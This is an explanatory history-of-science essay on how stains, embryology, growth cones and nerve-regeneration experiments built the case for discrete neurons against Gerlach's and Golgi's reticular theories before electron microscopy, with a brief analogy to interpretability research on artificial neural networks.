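# How convergent indirect evidence favored discrete neurons before electron microscopy

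## The question and why no microscope could answer it

The neuron doctrine holds that the nervous system consists of separate cells, each with its own fibres, which meet by contact. The rival reticular theory holds that a continuous network of fibres joins nerve cells, so that no one can say where one cell stops and the next begins. Anatomists argued over the two until the 1950s, when electron microscopes first showed a narrow gap between cells, but most had settled on separate cells long before that. Even the doctrine's best-known opponent, the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi, complained in his Nobel lecture, *The neuron doctrine* (Golgi, 1906), that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it.

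The researchers who argued that neurons were discrete cells had no clear picture of a single junction between them. They inferred this from stained tissue, embryos, injured nerves and reflexes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what computations go on inside a trained artificial neural network, are in a similar position today, with several indirect methods and no agreed way to observe the answer directly. Both cases raise the question of how far agreement among indirect methods can settle a dispute.

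### Cells, and an apparent exception

Cell theory was the background to the argument. Robert Hooke used the word "cell" in 1665 for the small units he saw in cork, and in 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed that all plant and animal tissue consists of cells. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) describes this history as the first step towards modern theories of the nerve cell. Rudolf Virchow added in 1855 that every cell comes from an earlier cell. By then anatomists knew that the brain contains cells. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the first clear sign came in 1837, when the Czech anatomist Johann Purkinje cut very thin slices of the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain, and saw large cells. The unresolved question concerned the fibres between the cells.

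A nerve cell has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of process that grow out from it. The dendrites are short and branch like a tree. The axon is a single long fibre; in a cell that drives a muscle, it runs from the spinal cord to that muscle. Otto Deiters, a German anatomist, used a needle under the microscope to separate single cells from the spinal cord of an ox. His drawings, published in 1865 after his death, show one straight axon and several branching dendrites. They also show fine fibres sprouting from the dendrites, which Deiters took for additional axons. Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues (2019) note in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi* that Wilhelm His proposed the word "dendrite" in 1889 and Albert von Kölliker introduced "axon" in 1896. In older texts, a dendrite is a "protoplasmic process" and an axon is a "nervous prolongation" or "axis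 cylinder".

In most tissues a microscopist could see the outline of a whole cell, but in nervous tissue this was not possible. The dyes then in use, chiefly carmine and hematoxylin, coloured only the cell body and the nearest stretches of its processes. DeFelipe (2025) points out in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* that this made it impossible to trace a thin axon along its course or to see its final branches. Beyond the coloured parts, microscopists saw a tangle of fine threads that they could not assign to particular cells.

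The idea of a tissue with nuclei but no boundaries between them had a precedent in muscle, where microscopists had found that a single cell holds many nuclei in one undivided mass. *The discovery of the growth cone* traces the idea of a continuous nervous network back to that finding. Many anatomists imagined nerve cells fused together like pieces of tubing, a comparison used in *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal*.

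### Gerlach's network and Golgi's network

Histories often speak of "the" reticular theory. There were at least two, and they put the continuity in different places.

Joseph von Gerlach, a German anatomist, published his version in 1871. Using carmine and gold chloride, he saw a very fine mesh in the grey matter, the part of the brain and spinal cord where the cell bodies lie. He took it for a network of dendrites, whose finest branches fused with those of other cells. In his scheme, some axons came directly from a cell body and others arose from the dendritic network. Any two cells were therefore connected through both their axons and their dendrites. This would also explain the fine fibres that Deiters had drawn on dendrites.

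Others later reported seeing such fusions. In 1893 Aleksander Dogiel drew two cells of the human retina sharing one thick dendrite. He used a camera lucida, which lays the microscope's image over the paper for tracing. DeFelipe cites the drawing as proof that careful tracing did not prevent observers from seeing connections that were not there.

Golgi's version depended on a stain he published in 1873. He hardened blocks of brain in potassium dichromate and then soaked them in silver nitrate. This filled a few cells, apparently at random, with black silver chromate and left the rest clear. For the first time, an observer could see a nerve cell with all its branches, and the slices were thick enough to follow the branches by changing the focus.

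Golgi used this stain to follow dendrites to their tips and found that they ended freely. He therefore rejected Gerlach's network, a position he repeated in 1906. Many of the tips lay against blood vessel walls, so he suggested that dendrites help feed the cell, though he allowed that they might also take part in its nervous activity.

The network that Golgi put in its place consisted of axon branches. He called it the diffuse nerve network and regarded it as an organ in its own right, present throughout the grey matter. To explain its make-up he divided nerve cells into two types. The axon of a first-type cell gives off side branches but remains a distinct fibre, and usually goes on to become part of a nerve or of the white matter. The axon of a second-type cell divides again and again near its origin until, in his words, it loses its individuality. Golgi listed four contributions to the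 network:

- side branches from the axons of first-type cells
- the whole axons of second-type cells, broken up into fine threads
- side branches of nerve fibres that run to first-type cells
- many other fibres, which divide until they too can no longer be told apart.

Sensory fibres entering the spinal cord reached the nerve cells only through the network, whereas motor fibres continued directly from a cell.

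The two theories disagree about what dendrites are for and which branches carry signals between cells. Showing that dendrites end freely refutes Gerlach's network but not Golgi's, since Golgi had shown this himself. To refute Golgi, someone had to show that the branches of axons end freely too.

The extent to which Golgi's theory required nerve fibres to fuse is less clear than his reputation suggests. In his 1906 Nobel lecture he reported connections between fibres that formed "a real, closed lattice-work". In the same passage he wrote that fusion was unnecessary, because the fibres were so fine, so close together and so free of insulation that an impulse could cross between them by contact alone. He then concluded that the network proved the anatomical and functional continuity of nerve cells. His drawings also changed over time. In *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, Raviola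 and Mazzarello (2011) found that the axon branchings of the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb appear independent of one another in the drawings he published between 1873 and 1885. The branchings merge into a mesh that fills a whole layer of the cerebellum only in the drawings for the 1906 lecture.

Golgi held throughout that nerve cells function together in large groups and never as individuals. Proof that the cells merely touch would have removed his best anatomical argument for that view, but would not have disproved it.

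### What a light microscope could resolve

In the year of Golgi's stain, 1873, the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out why better lenses would not help beyond a certain point. Light that passes through fine detail spreads out, and the finer the detail, the wider the angle. As *Super-Resolution Microscopy of Chromatin* explains, an objective lens cannot collect light that leaves the specimen at very wide angles, so information about the finest structures never enters the image. *Genetically encoded sensors enable micro- and nano-scopic decoding of transmission* gives the result as a formula for the smallest distance *d* at which two objects can still appear as two:

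*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α) = λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, *n* is the refractive index of the medium in which the lens forms its image (air or oil, for example), and α is the widest angle from the lens's axis at which light can enter. The numerical aperture, NA, is *n* times sin α. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), and a very good oil-immersion lens has a numerical aperture of about 1.4. That gives 550 / 2.8, or just under 200 nm (0.2 micrometres). Resolution is worse under everyday conditions. To avoid damaging Golgi's surviving slides, Bentivoglio and colleagues examined them with a lens of numerical aperture 0.65, which gives a limit of about 420 nm.

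The gap between nerve cells is far narrower than either figure. DeFelipe puts it at 10 to 20 nm, and *Neuronal synaptic architecture revealed by cryo-correlative light and electron microscopy* reports a fairly uniform width of about 20 nm across 18 junctions in frozen samples. The light microscope was therefore at least ten times too coarse, and greater magnification would only have enlarged the blur. A single black thread thinner than 200 nm may still appear as a faint line, wider than the thread really is, but two black threads that end 20 nm apart look like one thread.

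*Dynamics and recognition of glycosphingolipids in membranes* gives the resolution of an ordinary light microscope along the line of sight as about 800 nm, four times coarser than its resolution from side to side. Bentivoglio and colleagues measured two of Golgi's sections at between 150 and 200 micrometres thick, or roughly 190 to 250 times that distance. Where one fibre passed closely over another, the two could appear joined. Golgi's sections were about twice as thick as those of his chief opponent, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Bentivoglio and colleagues suspect that this thickness, which helped Golgi to see whole cells, also made it hard for him to trace individual axons.

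Light microscopy could also make the gap between two cells look too wide. Some silver stains colour only a skeleton of fine filaments inside the tip of an axon and leave the outer part of the tip clear. The observer then sees a space between the black ring and the next cell that is much wider than the true gap, because most of it is unstained axon. Neither an apparent join nor an apparent gap could therefore establish whether two cells were continuous or only in contact, and both theories were compatible with what a light microscope showed where they met.

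### Direct and indirect evidence

In this dispute, direct evidence means an image of the junction between nerve cells sharp enough to distinguish contact from continuity. No such image existed before the electron microscope, and *The Decade of Super-Resolution Microscopy of the Presynapse* also dates the first direct observation of the junction to that instrument. Indirect evidence is an observation of something else, such as the shape of a cell, its growth in the embryo, its decay after injury or the timing of a reflex. It bears on the junction only if we assume that separate cells would grow, decay or conduct differently from a fused network. If that assumption is wrong, even an accurate observation may not be evidence for or against contact.

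Interpreting direct images also requires assumptions about what preparation does to tissue. Conventional electron micrographs show a dark thickening at the receiving cell's membrane. The study of frozen junctions found no thickening there, but found extra dark material inside the gap instead. The gap appeared under both preparations, which is a good reason to trust it more than the thickening.

### Four claims in one doctrine

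Wilhelm Waldeyer, who gave the neuron its name in 1891, described nerve units as independent both anatomically and in their origin, and others soon added more. It is easy to take the result for plain cell theory applied to the brain. Guillery (2007), in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, argues that it claims a good deal more than cell theory does, and that much of the surplus no longer fits the evidence. The doctrine is easier to test in pieces:

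1. A nerve fibre and its cell body are one cell.
2. That cell arises from one embryonic cell.
3. It lives and dies as a unit.
4. It meets other cells by contact, without fusion.

Any of these claims could be true while another is false. An adult skeletal muscle fibre is a single unit, but it forms from many embryonic cells that fuse. A nerve cell built that way would satisfy claim 1 but violate claim 2. Nerve cells might also begin as separate cells and later fuse at their tips, which would be consistent with claim 2 but make claim 4 false. Golgi pressed this possibility in 1906, arguing that even if the young cells were independent, nobody could show that they stayed so. He pointed to cells in the deep layer of the skin, which anatomists had thought separate until newer methods revealed bundles of fibrils running between them.

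Claim 3 does not guarantee claim 4 either. In a continuous network with no boundaries between cells, each nucleus might still keep alive only the stretch of fibre nearest to it, and that stretch would die when cut off from the nucleus. Claim 4 could also be true without claim 1, if a nerve fibre were a row of many small cells that only touched end to end.

The two reticular theories conflict with different claims on the list. Gerlach's conflicts with claim 4 because it holds that dendrites fuse. It also conflicts with claim 1 for every axon that arises from the network, because such an axon has no cell body of its own. Golgi objected much less to claim 1. He said the continuity of cell and fibre was well known before anyone spoke of neurons, and disagreed only where fibres dissolve into his network. He considered claim 2 unproven, dismissed the usual argument for claim 3 as worthless, and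 rejected the independence of cells that claim 4 was supposed to establish.

A further claim is often added to these four, that impulses run in only one direction, from the dendrites and cell body into the axon and out along it. Cajal and the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten developed this rule, called dynamic polarization. Golgi said that it was not essential to the neuron theory, and logically he was right. Waldeyer's own 1891 statement of the theory allowed conduction both ways within a nerve unit. Cells that only touch might pass impulses in either direction, and a fused network could in principle contain a mechanism that restricts them to one.

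## Free endings in stained tissue

Golgi had shown that dendrites end freely, so his dispute with Cajal was about the branches of axons. To settle it, an anatomist had to follow an axon from its cell body to its last branches and see whether they also ended freely. The Golgi stain rarely allowed this in an adult brain.

### Why Cajal stained young brains

Cajal first saw a Golgi-stained slide in Madrid, probably in 1887, at the house of the psychiatrist Luis Simarro. In his memoir, *Recuerdos de mi vida* (1917), he compared grey matter to a dense felt of extremely fine threads. He could not trace these threads in thin slices, because a nerve cell's processes can be many millimetres or even centimetres long and soon leave the slice. He wanted very thick slices, which stay transparent only if the stain picks out a few cells, as Golgi's did. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and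 the Neuron Doctrine*, reports that the stain blackens 1 to 5 per cent of cells, for reasons that nobody has yet explained.

The stain was also erratic. Cajal made it more dependable by putting each block of tissue through the chemicals twice. But many axons acquire a fatty sheath, called myelin, as an animal matures, and according to *Cajal: Lessons on brain development* (de Castro, López-Mascaraque and De Carlos, 2007), he noticed that the silver stopped exactly where this sheath began. An adult axon might therefore seem to end close to its cell body when it actually continued, unstained, inside its sheath.

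To get around this, he stained embryos and very young animals, whose axons had little or no myelin, so the silver could fill an axon all the way to its target. Young fibres are also shorter and fewer, as Scientific American's *The Father of Modern Neuroscience Discovered the Basic Unit* points out, so more of each fits into a single slice and fewer others cross it.

This approach assumed that a young brain shows the adult plan in a simpler form. Rozo, Martínez-Gallego and Rodríguez-Moreno (2024), in *Cajal, the neuronal theory and the idea of brain plasticity*, connect this assumption with the "biogenetic law" of Fritz Müller and Ernst Haeckel, which held that an embryo repeats the evolutionary history of its species. Cajal needed only the weaker assumption that fibres end in the same way in young animals as in adults, though even this could mislead him, as he found in the cerebellum.

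### Baskets and climbing fibres

The surface of the cerebellum is a folded sheet with three layers. The outer, molecular layer contains fine fibres and some small star-shaped cells. The middle layer is a single row of large Purkinje cells, which send their dendrites up into the molecular layer and their axons down. Tiny granule cells fill the inner, granular layer, which lies above the white matter. Axons of the star-shaped cells run across the fold, while the finest fibres of the molecular layer run along it, so Cajal could choose the angle of his cut to follow one kind over a long distance.

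Cajal published his first results, on birds, in May 1888. The axon of a star-shaped cell passes above the row of Purkinje cells and drops branches onto them. Each branch splits into short, thick twigs, and the twigs of several axons form a basket around the body of a Purkinje cell. At the bottom, the basket tapers into a brush around the first stretch of the Purkinje cell's axon. In the same paper, quoted in translation in *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015), he wrote that he had looked for joins between axon branches in the brains of humans, monkeys, dogs and other animals and had not seen one. He called each nerve cell an "absolutely autonomous physiological canton".

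Not all of this evidence came from young tissue. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, describe the bird cerebellum of the 1888 paper as adult, so a critic could not dismiss its free endings as fibres that were still growing.

In 1889 Ramón y Cajal published a fuller account in French, *Sur l'origine et la direction des prolongations nerveuses de la couche moléculaire*, which described the baskets in humans, cats, dogs, guinea pigs, rabbits, hens and sparrows. He had not seen a twig in any of them cross the granular layer and continue into a fibre of the white matter. He also found the brushes in bird tissue treated with osmic acid and no silver, where each appeared as a faint brown cone below a Purkinje cell, with the cell's own axon running through it as a pale thread. This confirmed where the brush lies, but not where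 its separate twigs end. He acknowledged that the twigs inside the brush were so crowded that he could not say whether some of them fused.

Cajal's other main example was the climbing fibre, which enters the cerebellum from outside. It crosses the granular layer, passes the body of a Purkinje cell and winds along the trunk and main branches of the cell's dendrites. Sotelo (2008), in *Viewing the Cerebellum through the Eyes of Ramón Y Cajal*, dates the first detailed description, in the sparrow, to August 1888.

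Because he was studying young tissue, Cajal mistook a passing stage of development for the adult arrangement. In newborn dogs he saw fibres that rose from the white matter and branched around the bodies of Purkinje cells like a bird's nest, and in 1889 he announced them as a new type. By February 1890 he had found the intermediate stages and withdrew the claim. The nests were young climbing fibres that had not yet moved up onto the dendrites. The mistake did not affect the question of contact, since the fibres ended freely at both stages.

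### Do elaborate wrappings imply contact?

Cajal thought the baskets and climbing fibres were positive evidence for separate cells, beyond the lack of a visible join. In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (Ramón y Cajal, 1906), he argued that these wrappings served to secure and enlarge the contacts between cells, and that they would be "incomprehensible" if the cells were continuous. A single join would be enough to carry the impulse if a fibre and a Purkinje cell shared living substance, so the many closely fitted twigs would serve no purpose. But if the cells only touch, a larger area of contact might well make transmission more reliable.

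The argument is reasonable, but it depends on knowing what the wrapping is for. A defender of the network could reply that many joins conduct better than one, or that the twigs support or nourish the cell. Golgi needed a reply less than most, because he had already accepted that an impulse could cross between fibres by contact. Even if the basket works mainly by contact, a few of its twigs could still be fused.

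Later work supports Cajal's conclusion better than it supports his reason. Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Purkinje cell neurotransmission patterns cerebellar basket cells into zonal modules*, confirm that the branches around the cell body form synapses, the specialised junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. But electron microscopists found surprisingly few synapses in the brush around the axon, and physiologists later found that the brush also acts on the Purkinje axon very rapidly through its electric field. The most elaborate part of the wrapping therefore does not serve to multiply ordinary synapses. Cajal had suggested that impulses might pass by "a sort of induction or influence from a distance", which is closer to what the brush does than his argument about enlarged contacts.

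### The check with methylene blue

Apart from the osmic acid, all this evidence came from one chemical reaction that nobody understood. Methylene blue was a quite different kind of stain. Paul Ehrlich had introduced it for staining bacteria, and in 1886 he found that it coloured nerve fibres when he injected it into the blood vessels of a living animal. Aleksander Dogiel adapted the dye to thin, fresh slices of brain and spinal cord. The pictures from living and fresh tissue resembled Golgi's, which came from silver deposited in hardened tissue.

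Dogiel and Ramón y Cajal both stained the baskets with methylene blue, and Cajal reported in 1906 that the stain confirmed the connection by contact. Dogiel's agreement strengthens the evidence because he was willing to report fusions, as he did in the retina.

The two stains did not always agree. In 1888 Cajal had described short spines on the dendrites of Purkinje cells. Golgi and the Swiss-born anatomist Albert von Kölliker took them for needles of silver chromate on the surface of the cell. DeFelipe relates that in 1895 a researcher named Meyer looked for the spines with a variant of methylene blue and could not find them. The spines are real, and Rozo and colleagues recount that Cajal found them with methylene blue in 1896. Because the stains could disagree, their agreement over the baskets made an artefact of the silver less likely. But Meyer's result also exposes a weakness in Cajal's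 case against fusion, which relied on a search that had found none, because it shows that a competent search with a good stain could miss a structure that was there.

Some errors were common to both stains. Anatomists using either one would have missed a bridge between cells that was too fine to see with a light microscope.

### Berlin, 1889

Cajal's first papers had little effect outside Spain. They appeared in a journal that he produced, edited and paid for himself, according to *The discovery of dendritic spines by Cajal*. Bock quotes his complaint that foreign authors either ignored him or mentioned him with contempt. In October 1889 he took his slides to the meeting of the German Anatomical Society in Berlin so that others could examine them.

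Kölliker, then the senior figure in German microscopic anatomy, was the most interested of them. According to *Cajal's Interactions with Sherrington and the Croonian Lecture* (De Carlos and Molnar, 2019), Cajal's findings convinced him that year that the reticular theory was wrong. Kölliker learned Spanish to read Cajal's papers and used his authority to spread the results.

His change of mind carries weight because he had previously supported nerve networks. *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research* (Ferreira, Nogueira and DeFelipe, 2014) lists him among the earlier supporters and describes Gerlach as an enthusiast for his ideas on fusion. Cajal's slides were new to him, but he already knew the staining technique, so its novelty does not explain his change of mind. He had written about Golgi's investigations in 1887, and Ramón y Cajal cites him on how clearly the stain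 shows the course of nerve processes. He also did not accept everything Cajal told him and continued to doubt the spines.

Kölliker, Gustaf Retzius, Mihály von Lenhossék, Arthur van Gehuchten and others later confirmed Cajal's findings in their own work. This made it much less likely that Cajal had drawn what he wished to see. But where they relied on the Golgi stain, any fault in the stain could have misled them too.

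### Jellyfish and other simple animals

Evidence against fusion had come from simpler animals before Cajal began. In August 1877 the English physiologist Edward Schäfer, at the request of his friend George Romanes, looked for nerves in jellyfish. He stained the tissue with gold chloride and traced the fibres one by one. Schäfer, as quoted by Bock, described each fibre as "entirely distinct" and nowhere continuous with any other. Gerlach had used the same stain when he saw his network in vertebrates. Either jellyfish differ from vertebrates in this respect, or the packed fibres of grey matter only looked fused.

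The Norwegian zoologist Fridtjof Nansen, now better known as a polar explorer, used Golgi's method to study small sea animals from the fjords near Bergen. In April 1886 he visited Pavia, where Golgi worked, to learn more about the method. In his 1887 monograph, he reasoned that if nerve cells usually joined directly, joins between their processes should be common. He had examined a great many preparations without finding a definite join, and concluded that direct fusion "does not exist, as a rule".

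Nansen said explicitly that failing to find something is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it if it existed. Cajal mostly left this unsaid. Nansen also qualified his conclusion with "as a rule", which is about the strongest claim such a search can support. However, he did not fully support the neuron doctrine. Golgi cited him in 1906 for the view that nervous activity belongs to the web of fibrils and not to the cells.

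It was fair to ask whether such findings applied to vertebrates. Apáthy had reported fine conducting threads, or neurofibrils, passing from cell to cell in worms. Golgi granted that this ought to destroy the neuron theory, but he refused to extend the finding to vertebrates, even though doing so would have helped his own case. By the same standard, he was entitled to set aside Schäfer's findings in jellyfish and Nansen's in sea animals.

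### Golgi's reply and the limits of a stain

Golgi contradicted Cajal about the baskets. He said in his Nobel lecture that he had followed the same fibres from the same star-shaped cells and that they did not end on the Purkinje cells. He maintained that the fibres "only pass near" these cells and continue into the granular layer to join his network. He showed two drawings and called one an exact reproduction from life.

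Golgi and Cajal used the same stain on the same fibres but disagreed about where those fibres ended, and Golgi was wrong. Electron microscopists cited by Zhou and colleagues found that the brush ends at the initial segment of the Purkinje axon. Mazzarello attributes Golgi's network to axons of different cells that overlapped and interlocked in the microscope image. In 1906 the best reason to doubt Golgi was his own earlier drawings, which had kept the axon branches separate. Bentivoglio and colleagues report that most of his slides are lost, so nobody can now recheck his tracing with any confidence.

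Golgi also raised a more general objection, about the cells of the embryo. He argued that anatomists supposed these cells to be independent "only because we cannot prove that more intimate connections do exist". This fairly describes the weak point in Cajal's evidence, and Cajal's own record contains two examples of it.

In May 1888 Cajal wrote that he had never seen the axons of cerebellar granule cells enter the molecular layer. Three months later he reported that they do, and that they form the fine fibres that run along the fold. In 1889 he followed these fibres for 0.2 to 0.8 mm to what looked like free ends, but warned that they might continue where the silver had failed to stain them. By 1906 he held that each fibre runs the whole length of its fold. The apparent ends of 1889 were places where the staining stopped or the knife had cut the fibre.

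Repeated observation helps against only some failures of this kind. Suppose a real fusion has a one in ten chance of showing up each time an anatomist examines a suitable spot. The chance of missing it at 50 separate spots is then 0.9^50, or about one in 200, so finding none is strong evidence that fusions are rare. But if silver can never fill a bridge between two cells, the chance of seeing one is zero, and examining 50,000 spots provides no more evidence than examining 50.

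Cajal had some evidence that the endings were not just places where the silver had run out. The basket twigs repeatedly stopped around Purkinje cells in both birds and mammals, whereas incomplete staining would have ended them at random points. Sometimes the silver stained a basket but not the Purkinje cell inside it, which would be odd if the two were continuous. But silver also consistently stopped at the edge of the myelin, partway along a single cell, so a regular stopping point could reflect the chemistry of the stain rather than the boundary of a cell.

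Cajal needed an ending that he could recognise by its form. De Castro and colleagues describe how he found one in 1890, in the spinal cords of three- and four-day-old chick embryos, where he saw axons that ended in a swollen, often spiky tip called the growth cone. Such a tip is hard to mistake for a point where the silver stain stopped partway along an axon.

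## Nerve fibres growing out of single cells

The growth cone also indicated that a nerve fibre is an outgrowth of a single cell, because an axon whose tip pushes forward through the embryo must be part of the cell behind it. The Swiss anatomist Wilhelm His had already reached this conclusion without the Golgi stain.

### His's neuroblasts

Anatomists had long known that some nerve fibres are attached to cells. Rudolph Wagner teased nervous tissue apart with a needle in 1852 and found that only one of a nerve cell's many processes continues as a nerve fibre. Robert Remak soon saw the same arrangement in the motor cells of the ox (Fodstad, 2000). But a connection in the adult does not show whether the fibre grew out of the cell or formed separately along the route of the nerve and joined the cell afterwards.

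His looked for the answer in embryos. He hardened them, cut them into very thin slices with a microtome he had designed, and coloured the slices with ordinary dyes. Between 1879 and 1886 he examined twelve human embryos aged from 2 to 8½ weeks and saw that the nerves reached further out in the older ones, eventually entering the fingers. In papers published between 1886 and 1889 he described the cells that become nerve cells, which he named neuroblasts, as separate and pear-shaped, each tapering into a single fibre. He concluded that a nerve fibre grows out of one cell.

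This supports the first two claims of the neuron doctrine. If the fibre is an extension of the neuroblast from the start, fibre and cell body are one cell (claim 1). If the neuroblast absorbs no other cells as it grows, that cell comes from one embryonic cell (claim 2). But His described fibres before they reached their target cells, so his work could not show whether they touched those cells or fused with them (claim 4).

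Even on the first two claims, his evidence was incomplete. Each slice came from a dead embryo and showed a single moment, so he had to infer growth by arranging the embryos in order of age. Nerves would reach further out in older embryos whether each fibre lengthened at its tip or a row of cells turned into a fibre from the spinal cord outwards.

### The growth cone

Cajal turned to chick embryos for evidence that nerve cells are separate. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría (2015), in *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence on the study*, note that nobody had suspected that a growing tip existed. Cajal followed the axons of commissural cells, which start near the back of the spinal cord, run towards the belly side and cross over. Each axon widened at its end into a "cone-like lump" with short, thorny projections. He drew similar tips on axons leaving the cord for the muscles.

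Mihály von Lenhossék had also studied chick embryos. In 1890, the year of Cajal's discovery, he argued that the free end of a growing fibre drives it forward, but he did not describe any special structure there.

Cajal found fibres that ran unbroken from one cell body to one free tip, which is hard to reconcile with a fibre that forms by fusion. If a row of cells already lay along the route and each made its own stretch of the fibre, an anatomist looking partway through the process should find several disconnected stretches, each with a nucleus nearby, and some should not yet have joined the spinal cord. The tip's broad, spiky shape makes sense at the front of something pushing between other cells, but there is no obvious reason why the latest stretch of a fused chain should look like that.

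Cajal had inferred movement from still pictures, and his critics could suppose that the silver filled only the part of a chain of cells that had already turned into nerve, so that the "tip" marked how far the change had gone. By 1906 he had a partial answer from his reduced silver nitrate stain, which colours the neurofibrils, the fine threads inside a nerve cell. In chick embryos at about the sixtieth hour of incubation, these threads ran from the cell body into the cone and ended there in a point like a paintbrush. This stain did not colour the clear substance around the brush, but the Golgi stain did. The two stains coloured different parts of the tip but showed the fibre ending in the same place, which makes it less likely that the end was only a place where one stain had run out.

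### Chains of cells and ready-made bridges

Two rival accounts of the nerve fibre survived the discovery of the growth cone, and both had active supporters after 1900.

Theodor Schwann proposed the chain theory in 1839, and Francis Balfour, John Beard, Anton Dohrn and Albrecht Bethe later defended versions of it. As Ramón y Cajal summarised it in his Nobel lecture, the theory held that many cells migrate outwards and line up end to end, and that each produces a piece of fibre inside itself. The pieces would join into continuous axons, which would then fuse with the nerve cells of the spinal cord. The rest of the chain, including its nuclei, would become the sheath around the finished fibre. Anatomists call the cells of this sheath Schwann cells or sheath cells.

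The theory was plausible because muscle fibres do form in this way. A young nerve also looks much as the theory requires. The American embryologist Ross Harrison (1908), in *Embryonic Transplantation and Development of the Nervous System*, described it as a bundle of delicate fibres closely mixed with spindle-shaped cells. Anatomists could see these either as fibres with cells attached or as cells turning into fibres. Harrison compared Bethe's drawing of a 73-hour chick embryo with drawings of salmon embryos by His and by himself. He judged that the choice between the two views had been largely a matter of individual interpretation.

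Cajal thought that the chain theorists had chosen stains that did not pick out axons. Using his own silver method, he found that the nerves of two-day-old chick embryos consisted only of thin, unbroken processes, and that sheath cells appeared around them on the fourth day. He also stressed that nerve fibres inside the brain and spinal cord form without any Schwann cells. This evidence did not depend on examining an embryo at the right time, but it did not quite settle the matter, because a chain theorist could hold that fibres outside the brain and cord form differently.

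The other rival theory came from the German physiologist Victor Hensen, who proposed in 1864 that the cells of an embryo do not separate completely when they divide. Thin bridges of living substance remain between them, connecting all parts of the body before any nerve is visible. The bridges that carry impulses turn into nerve fibres, and the others disappear. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría call this the "catenary" theory, a name that Cajal gave to the chain theory. Unlike the chain theory, Hensen's did not require a row of sheath cells, and it held that a nerve cell was connected to its target from the beginning.

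Hensen's idea was attractive because it explained how nerves reach the right muscles. Many anatomists could not imagine how a fibre growing out of the spinal cord would find its way to the right muscle through a long stretch of other tissue. If the connection existed from the start, the fibre would not have to. Harrison considered this difficulty the main support for the theory, for which he saw very little direct evidence, but he admitted in 1908 that opinion had been moving towards Hensen for several years.

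Cajal's own explanation was that target tissues give off chemicals that attract growing axons, much as bacteria attract white blood cells. In 1908 this was still mostly conjecture. He later tested it in injured nerves and found that regenerating axons grew towards a graft of living nerve but not towards one he had killed with chloroform. Biologists identified the first such attractant in the embryo about a century after he proposed the idea.

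Hans Held, a German anatomist, combined the two views. He agreed that the fibre grows out of a neuroblast, but argued that it could grow only inside bridges already made by other cells, which it converted into nerve as it advanced. His drawings show the growth cone much as Cajal's do, with the end of a young fibre splitting into fine filaments, but Held took these filaments for the bridges themselves. Cajal studied similar material with the same methods and reported that the cone always lay outside other cells. Harrison doubted that anyone could tell from slices of preserved tissue whether a fibre was growing inside the bridges or winding among them. He also suspected that some of the bridges were merely protein that had clotted during preservation.

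Researchers could not decide between these accounts by studying slices of normal embryos, but they could do so by experiment, because the accounts differ on what a fibre needs in order to form.

| Account | Without sheath cells | Without central nerve cells | Nerve tissue alone, outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrowth (His, Cajal) | Fibres form | No fibres | Fibres form |
| Chain theory | No fibres | Fibres form, at least in part | No fibres without a row of cells along them |
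| Bridges (Hensen) | Fibres form | Uncertain, as the bridges may need a nerve cell's influence | No fibres |
| Outgrowth inside bridges (Held) | Fibres form | No fibres | No fibres |

The first two experiments could refute the chain theory. Only the third could separate His from Held.

### Cut nerves

Chain theorists drew some of their best evidence from injured adults. When a nerve is cut, the part beyond the wound breaks down, yet months later it may contain healthy fibres again. The English physiologist Augustus Waller argued in the early 1850s that the new fibres grow from the central stump, the end still connected to the brain or spinal cord, as fibres do in an embryo.

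Others thought the outer stump could rebuild its own fibres. Barbara (2022), in *The concept of tissue regeneration*, traces this view to Moritz Schiff in 1854 and to Jean-Marie Philippeaux and Alfred Vulpian a few years later. They saw tubes in the outer stump and believed the old axons were still inside, but only the sheaths had survived. Schiff also argued, reasonably, that some patients regained the use of an injured nerve sooner than new fibres seemed able to grow. Barbara notes that neighbouring nerves may have taken over in these patients, and that thin new fibres were easy to miss without dyes. According to the French anatomist Louis Ranvier, even Waller came to accept self-regeneration, though Ranvier himself returned to Waller's original theory.

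Around 1900 Bethe and several others revived the idea of self-regeneration to support the chain theory. They argued that if an outer stump cut off from every nerve cell could make new fibres, the sheath cells must have made them. Cajal listed Arthur van Gehuchten, who had been his ally on almost everything else, among those who had drawn this conclusion.

Cajal spent two years on the question. He cut the sciatic nerve, the main nerve of the hind leg, in young rabbits, dogs and cats, and examined it at different times afterwards with reduced silver nitrate, which stains new fibres before they have any myelin. After three days, many axons in the central stump had an old stretch, still in its myelin sheath, that continued as a thin, pale new stretch into the scar. The new stretch often branched, and each branch ended in a swelling like the tip of an embryonic axon. Aldo Perroncito, who worked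 in Golgi's laboratory, saw the first sprouts at the beginning of the second day. Cajal saw them enter the scar at the end of the second day or the beginning of the third.

This timing counts against the chain theory because the sprouts appear before the sheath cells multiply and form the columns that were supposed to produce the new fibres. The direction of growth also counts against it. Seventy-two hours after the cut, fibres from the scar were entering the outer stump and branching, and the swellings on their branches pointed away from the spinal cord. If the fibres had formed in place, there would be no reason to expect their growing tips to all point the same way.

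That left the cases in which the outer stump seemed to have recovered by itself. Investigators had put an obstacle between the two stumps to stop them from reuniting. Three or four months later the outer stump often contained new fibres, although no cord of nerve joined it to the centre. Cajal and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinescu searched the tissue in between with the silver stain and found many fibres there. The fibres were scattered through the gaps between muscles, without forming a cord visible to the naked eye, and had reached the outer stump by long detours around the obstacle. The chain theorists had missed them because their stains did not colour fibres without myelin.

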